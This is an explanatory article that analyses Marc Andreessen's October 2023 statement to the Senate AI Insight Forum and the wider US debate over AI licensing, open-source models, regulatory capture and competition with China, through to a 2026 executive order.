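# Marc Andreessen's written statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum on innovation (October 2023)

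## The statement and the Senate forum it was written for

On 24 October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a four-page written statement on artificial intelligence to a closed meeting of United States senators. In it he asks Congress to let American companies build AI as fast as they can and to leave open-source AI unregulated. He opposes licensing rules, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. He also wants government and industry to work together to keep the United States ahead of China. The meeting was the second of nine AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened that autumn to prepare for legislation.

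### Andreessen and his interests

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers. In 2009 he co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. He has sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, since June 2008, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance* page. Seven months before the forum, a16z led a $150 million investment in the chatbot maker Character.AI, which TheWrap reported had a $1 billion valuation and no revenue.

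These interests do not fully align. A licensing requirement would hurt a firm that invests in startups by making it harder for them to enter the market, but it might have protected Meta, a large established company, from new competitors. Meta had also released its Llama 2 language models for public download in July 2023, so any limit on open release would have hurt it. Andreessen's defence of open-source AI therefore suited both his firm and Meta, while his attack on licensing suited his firm more clearly than Meta.

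This shaped how critics read his invitation, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong. Nicole Gill, who runs the advocacy group Accountable Tech, told supporters in a campaign email that "fortunately billionaires like Andreessen" would not be the only people in the room, and warned against a profit-driven free-for-all.

Andreessen's and a16z's interests in AI policy have grown since 2023. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* describes two sales of a16z-backed AI startups in 2026, the coding tool Cursor to SpaceX and the model marketplace OpenRouter to Stripe. The firm also signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint industry statement in favour of openly released models. In June 2026 Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leadership. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen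 joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* that a16z has billions invested in areas affected by the decisions the board helps to shape. The 2023 statement predates these events, but people who read its national security passage now will probably have them in mind.

### Nine meetings without cameras

Congress usually learns about a subject through public committee hearings, and several committees may hold separate hearings on the same topic. Schumer thought this process was too slow for AI. He and Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, set up a series of roundtables that ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023. In a conversation that a16z published, Young later said that invited experts sat at long tables, without cameras, while senators listened and took notes. Ordinary hearings and bills would come afterwards. More than 150 experts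 took part in the nine sessions, which covered subjects including the workforce, elections, copyright and national security.

The forum's sessions were held behind closed doors, which drew complaints from the start. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running log of the series, recorded Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection that private sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for making law. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer did post the participants' written statements online, including Andreessen's, in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

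The second forum lasted three hours, half as long as the first, and had 21 invited participants. They included three prominent investors, Andreessen, John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins and Steve Case of Revolution. Also on the list were Aidan Gomez, who ran Cohere, a company that builds language models, and Stella Biderman, who ran EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. The heads of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and of the AFL-CIO trade union federation's technology institute attended, as did Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, former White House advisers who had worked on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, came as president of the Future of Life Institute, which had called that spring for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. About 20 senators and 60 staff members attended at least part of the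 session, according to VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*. The first forum had drawn more than 65 senators.

Schumer divided innovation into two halves. "Transformational" innovation meant new cures, better education, and stronger national security. "Sustainable" innovation meant work to limit the harms. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, he listed among those harms job loss, racial and gender bias, and the risk that the technology "goes off the rails altogether". The second half invited discussion of guardrails, but Andreessen's statement is almost entirely about the first.

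### The statement in outline

Andreessen begins by arguing that people do better in most parts of life when they have more intelligence to draw on, and that AI will multiply what they have. Much of this passage comes from "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay he had published on 6 June. He then turns to open-source AI, his term for AI whose code and models anyone may inspect, change and share. He wants it free of regulation, and in defending it he asserts that developers have solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its outputs. Third, he presents AI as a national security contest with China that the United States has to win.

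The statement closes with what he calls a "simple plan", in five points:

1. Large AI companies should be free to build as fast and as aggressively as they can, but government should not shield them from competition.
2. Startups should have the same freedom to build, and should compete with the large companies on open terms.
3. Open-source AI should spread freely and compete with both, with no regulatory barriers in its way.
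4. Government and the private sector should together use AI to strengthen society's defences against people who would do harm with it.
5. The United States should put its companies, its scientists and its government to work on beating China to global leadership in AI.

In his first three points, Andreessen mostly lists things government should not do, but in the last two he asks it to act. His plan therefore leaves government a role in AI, which matters when interpreting reports of consensus at the forum.

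### Code and weights

Most of the argument over open-source AI in 2023 concerned large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Given a stretch of text, such a model computes which fragment is likely to come next. It adds a fragment and repeats the process to produce an answer, an essay or a computer program. Its computations depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts a huge body of text well.

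A model's code sets out the arithmetic that combines the weights. It is fairly short, and a programmer can read it line by line, which nobody can do with the weights. Somebody who has only the code must repeat the training to get a working model, and training the largest systems of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Somebody who also has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further on new material, and remove safeguards that the developer put in. A model whose weights are public is an open-weight model, whether or not its developer has published the training data and code.

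The senators received Andreessen's statement and an opposing one on the same day. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, called the publication of weights "an irreversible act", because a developer cannot recall copies that other people hold. He wanted independent audits and a licence before anyone deployed a highly capable general-purpose system, with limits on publishing weights as a condition of the licence. Andreessen directly rejected that in his third point.

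### What participants reported from the room

There is no public transcript, so the written statement is the only full record of what Andreessen told the forum. Evan Smith, who ran the supply-chain company Altana, told VentureBeat that Andreessen "was provocative" and that the debate was healthy. Participants put little more than this on record about him. Some of the reporting drew instead on "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Andreessen had published eight days earlier. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) called him a star guest at the coming forum and quoted the manifesto's line that a pause in AI development that costs preventable deaths "is a form of murder". That quotation is not evidence of what he told the senators.

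Accounts of the meeting agree most on money. Venkatasubramanian told TIME that every hand went up when Schumer asked whether AI innovation needed significant federal funding. The figure that came out of the session was at least $32 billion a year outside defence, to be reached in steps of $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion. It originated in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, was among the 21. The accounts differ on how complete the agreement was. In his closing remarks, Schumer said "almost all" of the experts had called for sustained federal investment. A day later, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan*, he spoke of "universal agreement" on significant investment, with "just about everybody" treating $32 billion as a floor.

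Participants agreed on less about the role of government than it seemed. At the first forum, which Andreessen did not attend, Schumer had asked whether government needed to play a role in *regulating* AI, and everyone had raised a hand. He reminded the second group of this at the start. He then reported that the second group's consensus was that government "had to be involved". A person can hold that view while opposing every licensing bill in Congress, and points four and five of Andreessen's plan would count as government involvement.

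The participants differed on how much to regulate AI. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that the tension was "very visible in the room", though not insurmountable. Without naming anyone, Smith said one of the most extreme positions he heard was a call for a new federal agency to "regulate and license all things AI", and he was glad that others had firmly objected. Venkatasubramanian was pleasantly surprised by how forcefully people from business had argued for regulation. Senator Rounds mentioned disagreement over how to handle large language models and over who controls the open-source and private databases behind AI tools.

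Tegmark was the unhappiest of the participants who spoke to reporters. In FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023), he called the meeting productive but complained of "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks", including the risk that AI more capable than people might escape human control. He said he was the only one who had really raised the subject, and that another invited speaker had said outright that the group should not discuss it. He did not name that speaker, and there is no basis for assuming he meant Andreessen. Other participants' accounts agree that the topic took up little time, though they minded less. Venkatasubramanian said that the expected issues "came up but didn't dominate", and Givens was glad the conversation was more nuanced than a clash of extremes.

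Andreessen's firm returned to the series on 6 December, when its partner Martin Casado attended the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, warned that "AI doomerism" would lead to misguided regulation. Participants at that session argued over whether alarm about AI was sincere or served regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms bend the rules to their own advantage. The capture theory is central to Andreessen's case against licensing, but attendees told Miller that participants quickly dismissed it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell voiced the opposite suspicion to Miller, that the people who put the chance of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

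### The roadmap of May 2024

The four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in a roadmap for Senate committees in May 2024. The roadmap lists things for the committees to consider and is not binding.

The second forum's clearest influence was on funding. The senators asked Congress to reach $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible", and proposed emergency appropriations to close the gap. Their summary of the forum also lists "avoiding regulatory roadblocks that could inadvertently compromise market competition" among the participants' suggestions. This is close to Andreessen's position, but the summary doesn't say who suggested it, and Smith had made much the same point to reporters. The roadmap backs a federal study of which laws affect AI innovation, including the ability of "companies of all sizes" to compete.

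The senators took no side on open source. They asked committees to investigate the different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open, which falls well short of Andreessen's demand for no barriers to open source. They also did not treat the black box problem as solved. They wrote that the opacity of some AI systems "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works.

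The roadmap proposes no licence for AI developers, although Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, alleged in The Information after its release that major incumbents had used the forums to push for licensing. It is hard to credit Andreessen with the omission, given how many people advised the senators. Young told Casado that his colleagues had generally come to favour regulation with "a light touch".

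Some of the senators' proposals could still restrict developers. They asked committees to work out when the law should require a model to be evaluated before release, and when, if ever, export controls should apply to powerful AI systems. They also wanted a test for when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. A developer could not lawfully publish the weights of a classified model, whatever the licensing rules.

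## The promise of added intelligence and the debt to Andreessen's essays

The general case for AI at the start of Andreessen's statement has four steps:

1. People with more intelligence do better in almost every area of life.
2. Human intelligence built civilisation and has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years.
3. AI augments human intelligence, meaning that it adds to what people can work out for themselves.
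4. AI will therefore improve nearly everything people care about, "if we let it".

The passage repeats almost word for word the opening of the June essay, which a16z published on its own site, so the essay helps explain points that the statement makes only briefly.

The meaning of "intelligence" changes during the argument. In the first step, it is a trait of individual people, which psychologists measure with tests. In the second, it includes everything people have discovered, written down and organised over thousands of years. By the third, it is a service that anyone with an internet connection can rent, so evidence about the trait doesn't automatically apply to the service.

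### From clever people to clever tools

In the June essay Andreessen calls the first step "the most validated core conclusion of social science" and lists 18 areas where smarter people do better, from income and health to parenting. Solid research supports this, though the effects are often modest. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance at about 0.31, which means that test scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in performance between workers.

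A correlation also doesn't establish the cause, since people who score well often had more schooling and richer parents. Even if intelligence alone explained the correlation, a chatbot might not give people the same benefits. An intelligent person can spot a bad answer, remember what she learned last year, and work out which question to ask next. Someone with a chatbot gets answers but may have none of those abilities. To find out how a chatbot affects people, researchers have to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with people who didn't get it.

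Some of the 18 outcomes are also relative. Occupational status and leadership depend partly on being ahead of other people, and a tool that everybody has cannot put everybody ahead. Health, longevity and learning are different, because one person can gain without anyone else losing.

Andreessen could rely on the weaker premise that better reasoning about a problem tends to produce better solutions, whoever or whatever does the reasoning. That is plausible for drug discovery or engineering. It supports a forecast of progress in those fields, but offers much less support for claims about the lives of people who simply have access to the tool.

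### Ten thousand times richer?

Average world income is now roughly $20,000 per person a year, in 2021 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living between countries. If the figure of 10,000 is right, the average person 4,000 years ago had an income of about $2 a year, or half a cent a day.

Nobody could have lived on that. The economic historian Angus Maddison put bare subsistence at about $400 a year in 1990 prices, or around $800 in 2021 prices. The World Bank's current line for extreme poverty is $3 a day. If the average person 4,000 years ago lived at Maddison's subsistence level, average income has since risen about 25-fold. Income in the United States, at about $75,000 per person, is a little over 90 times that level. A 10,000-fold rise from subsistence would put average world income at $8 million a year.

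Andreessen may have been thinking of total world output. Estimates of the world's population around 2000 BC run from about 30 million to 70 million, against more than 8 billion now. Multiplying that growth by the 25-fold rise in income makes total output some 3,000 to 7,000 times larger, which is near his order of magnitude, but total output doesn't measure the standard of living. He could also argue that income figures miss the value of new and better goods. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the labour needed to buy a given amount of light has fallen by a factor of several hundred thousand since Babylonian times. Light is an extreme case, though, and the labour needed to buy food and housing has fallen far less.

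A 25-fold rise is still enormous, so the argument survives the correction, but the timing of the rise is more of a problem. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, quotes the writer Marian Tupy, who observes that a Sumerian of 4000 BC would have found England at the Norman Conquest "quite familiar", and that living standards took off only in the eighteenth century. People could then do more with their intelligence, though they had not suddenly become cleverer. Historians credit some mixture of science, markets, fossil fuels and political institutions, but still dispute the proportions. Intelligence was necessary for the take-off, but for thousands of years it had not been sufficient. A large new supply of it might therefore run into other limits, such as slow clinical trials or a shortage of electricity. Andreessen partly concedes this in the manifesto, where he names energy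 alongside intelligence as a cornerstone of growth and gives markets much of the credit, but the statement's opening relies on intelligence alone.

### Augmenting workers and replacing them

Alondra Nelson, the former White House science adviser, gave the same forum a less certain account of how AI affects work. Her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Nelson, 2023) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace 300 million full-time jobs. The same research suggested that AI could instead complement or create jobs, and raise global GDP by 7 per cent.

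The same tool can both extend a worker's skill and replace it. A translator who uses a language model for first drafts may finish three contracts a day instead of one, and she gains as long as clients still need her to check the result. Once the drafts are good enough to use directly, clients need fewer translators, and those who remain compete with anyone who can operate the software.

Andreessen answers this worry in the June essay. He argues that when machines make production cheaper, prices fall and customers spend what they save on new things, which somebody has to make. Wages also rise, because employers compete for workers who now produce more. In the manifesto he adds comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology".

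Two centuries of industrial history broadly support him. But comparative advantage shows only that people will have something worth trading, not that they can live on what they get for it. If a machine does a job for a dollar an hour, few employers will pay a person much more for the same work. In the June essay, Andreessen considers the extreme case, in which machines replace all existing labour, and answers that prices would fall almost to zero and spending power would soar. But people without wages have spending power only if they own assets or receive transfers. In the manifesto, he dismisses the best-known transfer, a universal basic income, as a way of turning people into "zoo animals". His whole reply depends on his expectation that new work will keep appearing.

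Nelson was also hopeful about AI. She spoke of using it to prevent cancers and decarbonise the economy, and told the senators that "now is not the time to pause". But while Andreessen expects the benefits to arrive if government stays out of the way, Nelson thought that whether they reach most people is "entirely up to us". She thought AI systems were already harming people through wrongful imprisonment, refused mortgages and lost jobs. She also thought the absence of rules was "handcuffing innovation", because companies and researchers did not know what the law would require of them.

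To show that regulation can encourage invention, she cited the Clean Air Act and catalytic converters, the Clean Water Act and modern wastewater treatment, and federal aviation rules and quieter aircraft. These are good examples of rules steering engineers towards a public goal. In each, the regulator could measure the pollution or noise and set a target for it, which is harder to do for discrimination or misinformation. The examples also don't show that regulated industries innovate more overall. But they do refute the idea that regulation and progress always conflict, and "if we let it" gets much of its force from that idea.

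### Two predictions and how to test them

Two of the statement's predictions are concrete enough to test at least partly. One is that every child will have an AI tutor. *Marc Andreessen's vision of the digital daemon* (Carrigan, 2024) quotes the June version of this prediction, in which the tutor is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful" and stays beside the child at every step of development.

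How much a child learns from such a tutor would depend on whether she uses it to augment her own work or to replace it. If she asks for an explanation or more practice questions, she still has to do the thinking, but if she has the tutor write her essay, she gets a better essay and misses the practice of writing it.

Access to an AI tutor therefore does not guarantee that pupils learn more. A fair trial would give the tutor to randomly chosen classes and later test every pupil without it. Even that trial would provide little evidence about the tutor Andreessen describes, because no child has yet grown up with one, and schools have often moved on to newer models by the time a careful trial is published.

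He also predicts that productivity growth will accelerate dramatically across the economy. Output per hour in American business has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year on average since the Second World War. At that rate it doubles in about 33 years. If AI doubled the growth rate, doubling would take about 17 years.

An acceleration on that scale would eventually show up in national growth figures, but early figures are weak evidence either way. A single year's figure is noisy, open to revision, and does not show what growth would have been without AI. The gains may also take time to appear, as they did with electric motors, which factories took decades to reorganise around. Andreessen gave the senators no date for his prediction, so a year of ordinary growth is evidence only against a fast acceleration. The phrase "if we let it" makes the prediction even harder to test, because supporters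 can blame almost any disappointment on regulation.

### What the senators got of the June essay

The statement's only link goes to Andreessen's June essay, which he wrote with Washington in mind. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Shin (2023) reported his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had reached the capital. Andreessen gave that explanation to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who wrote in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he generally agreed with Andreessen's view of AI.

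Most of the nearly 7,000-word essay deals with five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects the first four and accepts the fifth. He then adds a danger of his own, that China will dominate AI. For the four-page statement, he dropped the long rebuttals and kept the two dangers he believes in, which became the fourth and fifth points of his plan.

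He also dropped most of the invective. In June he called concern about AI risk a "cult" and described professional safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers". Several such researchers were at the forum. The statement also omits the forecast of a "golden age" for the creative arts, which Guzman (2023) picked out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*.

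A comparison with the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a technology blogger, confirms that the statement keeps the June essay's five-point plan in the same order. In June, Andreessen wanted to stop large companies from forming a protected cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk", a phrase that The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quoted at the time. The statement makes an important change by calling the claims "speculative" instead of "incorrect".

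"Incorrect" means that the dangers are not real, while "speculative" means only that nobody has demonstrated them, which is much easier to defend. The weaker claim fits one of the essay's arguments, that believers in catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. It is also a concession, whether or not he intended one, because governments often guard against unproven dangers, and a senator could accept every word of the new version and still want precautions.

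Andreessen changed the open-source point less. In both plans, he wants open-source AI to proliferate and compete with companies of every size, without regulatory barriers. He made a larger change to his argument for it. In June he argued that everyone should have access to AI, and that nobody could contain what is only "math and code" anyway. For the Senate, he added the claim that developers had solved the black box problem.

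### The manifesto, eight days earlier

The manifesto runs to about 5,200 words, mostly short declarations that begin "We believe". It covers nuclear power, population, Nietzsche and the settlement of other planets, and AI takes up a small part of it.

The manifesto's themes still overlap with the statement's. In the manifesto, Andreessen calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and says it "makes everything better". He also writes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, and he counts regulatory capture among his enemies. These two beliefs are consistent if cartels survive mainly with the state's help, as the first point of his Senate plan assumes. He also wants America and its allies to be strong, and traces military and economic strength to technology. The two texts agree less about government. Andreessen fiercely opposes central planning in the manifesto, but in the statement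 he asks government to help organise a national effort against China. He does accept in the manifesto that markets should pay for defence and basic research, which partly reconciles the two positions.

Two of the best-known passages in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" have no counterpart in the statement. The first describes preventable deaths caused by slowing AI as a "form of murder". Andreessen counts the people a delay might kill but not those it might save, so the argument works only for readers who already think the risks are negligible. The second is a list of enemies. Andreessen writes that these are bad ideas, not bad people, but the list includes "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", which are the professional fields of many who disagree with him.

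The list hurt the manifesto's reception among reviewers. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) took his faith in technology seriously but said he had "jumped the shark" near the end. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed his claim to be neither. That claim is hard to reconcile with a text in which he foresees 50 billion people on Earth and prices close to zero. The blog post *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* was harsher, saying that the manifesto collected nearly every "right-libertarian fantasy" and concealed a deeply pessimistic view of the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

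Admirers welcomed the change of mood. A16z still promotes the manifesto. In January 2026 it reissued a podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), and praised the essay in an accompanying note for challenging a "prevailing pessimistic narrative" about technology. Max Olson shared the manifesto with his readers and found it "very closely aligned" with his beliefs, but then asked whether the ideology was slowly becoming a religion.

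The statement is more an abridgement of the June essay than an echo of the manifesto. Its opening argument and its plan come from the essay, often in the same sentences, and most of what it shares with the manifesto is also in the essay.

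## The argument against licensing and restrictive regulation

Andreessen's plan begins by asking Congress not to let large AI companies form a government-protected cartel. In 2023 the most likely form of protection was a licensing requirement, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly asked the Senate for one.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licences for the most capable models later that month.

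Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led that subcommittee and took up the idea. At a July hearing, Blumenthal listed a licensing regime for high-risk AI development, independent testing, limits on certain uses, and transparency as separate measures (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). In September the two senators published a short framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

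Licensing is only one of several ways to regulate a developer. Andreessen's statement does not discuss the alternatives one by one:

- A testing duty obliges the developer to look for dangers, but it can then go ahead without anyone's permission.
- A disclosure duty obliges the developer to tell the public or a regulator what the model can do, how the company tested it, or what has gone wrong.
- Liability makes the developer pay for harm afterwards.

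Safety testing and licensing can overlap. At the July hearing, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release. If a government body decides what counts as a pass, that requirement is in effect a licence.

### The capture argument

Spelled out, Andreessen's case against licensing runs like this:

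1. The dangers that would justify a licence are speculative.
2. A licence costs a startup more, in proportion to its means, than it costs an incumbent (a large, established company).
3. Incumbents have the lawyers and contacts to shape the rules, and will shape them against newcomers.
4. The public does better when companies compete than when a few of them have the market to themselves.

If all four hold, licensing makes AI more expensive and less inventive, and gives the public nothing certain in return.

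The word "speculative" fits some dangers better than others. Nobody has demonstrated that AI could wipe out humanity. But Amodei told the July hearing about a study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts found that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Based on that study, he expected a substantial risk within two or three years.

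Ben Horowitz, who co-founded a16z with Andreessen, answered this kind of forecast in a July 2024 podcast, which Mike Masnick quotes on the blog Techdirt. Horowitz said that government should regulate problems when they start happening, and should not outlaw cars just because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Waiting worked fairly well for cars because each accident killed only a few people and legislators could learn from the early ones, but it works badly if the first accident could be enormous.

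The point about costs is sound, within limits. If a licence application cost $5 million, it would use a third of the money of a startup that had raised $15 million, but only 0.05 per cent of the yearly budget of a company that spends $10 billion. Delay may hurt even more, since a startup with a year's cash cannot wait six months for an answer. There is also evidence from Europe that a law can favour large companies even without requiring a licence. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites dropped many of their smaller technology suppliers and Google's share of the market grew.

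Legislators can exempt small developers, though, based on revenue or the computing power used to train a model. Altman proposed something like this in May 2023, so the crudest version of the argument, that licensing would crush every startup, did not apply to his proposal. Andreessen could still reply that the startups that matter most to competition are those trying to catch up with the leaders, and that they will cross any threshold just as they begin to threaten those leaders. A threshold may also exempt small models that are dangerous. Legislators have to balance these two problems, but a high enough threshold would answer most of the complaint about costs.

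Andreessen explains why incumbents would want regulation using "Bootleggers and Baptists", an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle's example, from 1983, was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Andreessen applies the idea to Prohibition in the June essay, and he returned to it that July on a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, after which the largest banks grew even larger.

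Several of the banks in the banking example had already grown by buying failing rivals during the 2008 crisis, which weakens the comparison. It still fits part of what happened in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft both asked for licences. But incumbents disagreed because they had different products to protect. IBM argued against licences at the same May hearing as OpenAI, and Meta also had reason to oppose them.

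Even if a company supports regulation only for profit, as Andreessen's "bootleggers" do, the danger it warns about may still be real. Seat belt makers gain from laws that require seat belts, but seat belts still save lives. Andreessen writes in the June essay that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits. a16z's arguments should also be judged on the merits, even though its investments stand to gain if licensing fails.

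Andreessen has good reason to expect competition to lower prices and widen choice. He argues that even startups that fail put pressure on the large companies. It is less clear that competition makes products safer when the harm falls on people who are not customers, since a company that spends three months on testing may lose the market to one that doesn't. Hawley shared Andreessen's fear of concentration, and at the July hearing he described a world in which "one or two or three corporations" control AI as the true nightmare. He still backed a licensing framework two months later.

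People outside the industry also worried about regulatory capture. In February 2024 the British House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that large technology companies could capture AI policy, partly because officials relied on a small pool of private-sector experts. It wanted the government to make open competition an explicit aim and to guard against conflicts of interest. But the committee also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, so it evidently thought a government could regulate AI without giving incumbents control of the market.

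### Tegmark's case for a licence

Tegmark made the fullest opposing case in his statement to the same forum. Under the licence he proposed, developers would have to show that a system was suitable for release, or the government would refuse it. He would have refused permission even to develop what he called uncontrollable AI, meaning systems that far exceed people at almost every mental task, until adequate safeguards existed.

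Besides licensing, he wanted the government to create a central federal authority to oversee general-purpose AI and to require companies to register large purchases of computing power and large training runs. Developers would be liable for harm, without the legal shield that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He also asked for security standards to stop thieves and foreign governments from taking models, and for more federal money for safety research.

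Tegmark claimed that such regulation would help innovation. The Federal Aviation Administration made air travel safe enough to become ordinary, and American drug companies lead the world under the Food and Drug Administration. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, made a similar point after Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared Amodei's proposals to the DMV, which issues driving licences. Many industries thrive under safety rules, but these examples do not answer Andreessen's worry about newcomers, because very few companies make large airliners and small drug companies often need a big partner to pay for the final trials.

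Tegmark's other example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He blamed inadequate oversight, and argued that the public backlash then stopped new reactors for more than 30 years. However, the plant already had a federal licence, and orders for new reactors had been falling before the accident. Andreessen could cite the same history to argue that licences don't prevent accidents and that the rules written after one can badly damage an industry. Tegmark would presumably reply that this is why good rules have to come before the accident.

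### The race with China

Andreessen's other argument against heavy regulation is that rules that slow American companies would give China the advantage. He told the senators that AI will bring military, economic and ideological power, and that China's government wants it for authoritarian ends. He had already seen this argument work in Washington. Fortune (2023) reported in July of that year that, according to Andreessen, officials have "a completely different conversation" once China comes up and start wanting American technology companies to succeed.

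The argument assumes that regulation would slow America but not China, yet China was already regulating AI. Since August 2023, its rules had required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public, which is closer to licensing than anything Congress has passed. Chinese developers still advanced quickly, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The Chinese rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence of how safety licensing would affect AI development, but they show that a country can require permission and remain a serious competitor.

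Regulation can also slow the rival. At the July hearing, Amodei proposed securing the supply of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, so that America would have "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. On this view, a country can give up some of its lead for safety. Andreessen would answer that nobody knows how large the lead is, which is a fair reason to keep tests short but not to skip them. Tegmark rejected the race itself, arguing that winning offers no protection if the winner cannot control what it builds.

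There is also a tension in Andreessen's plan, because he wants startups to receive no government help yet asks government, science and industry to act "in concert" for global dominance. A government that does so has to choose which companies to fund, buy from and trust with secrets, and it will often choose the largest, which is a common route to regulatory capture. The manifesto's allowance for defence and basic research does not solve the problem, because his Senate plan is not limited to those areas.

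### SB 1047 and a16z's proposals to Congress

Andreessen's firm soon fought California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It would not have required developers to get a licence, but they would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. The state could have sued them over serious harm.

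A16z campaigned hard against California's SB 1047. In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat" to startups, and a16z partner Martin Casado became one of the bill's most prominent opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. One of his reasons was that the bill covered only the largest models, a limit that protected startups but that he said might give the public a false sense of security.

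The big companies did not behave as the capture argument would predict. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Perhaps incumbents like regulation only when they expect to shape it, which would fit OpenAI's support for a federal licence and its opposition to a state bill. According to Fortune (2024), Casado told a conference that December, "I've got a bias, right?" He added that a venture capitalist should have a voice in the conversation but should not drive it, as he had done.

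Andreessen fears that an industry will use rules to shut out newcomers. His argument does not cover the opposite problem, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture, where an industry weakens the rules that apply to it.

By December 2025 a16z was offering Congress its own proposals. It asked for a single national law in place of state rules on how companies develop models, with states still free to punish harmful uses. On an a16z podcast, its policy staff had summed up the approach as "regulate use, not development". a16z also accepted some duties for developers, including a national standard for what they must disclose about their models. This is more moderate than the 2023 statement might suggest. Punishing misuse works against a fraudster, but it helps less when a model causes harm that no user intended.

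### The restrictions of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model with advanced cyberattack abilities for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing.

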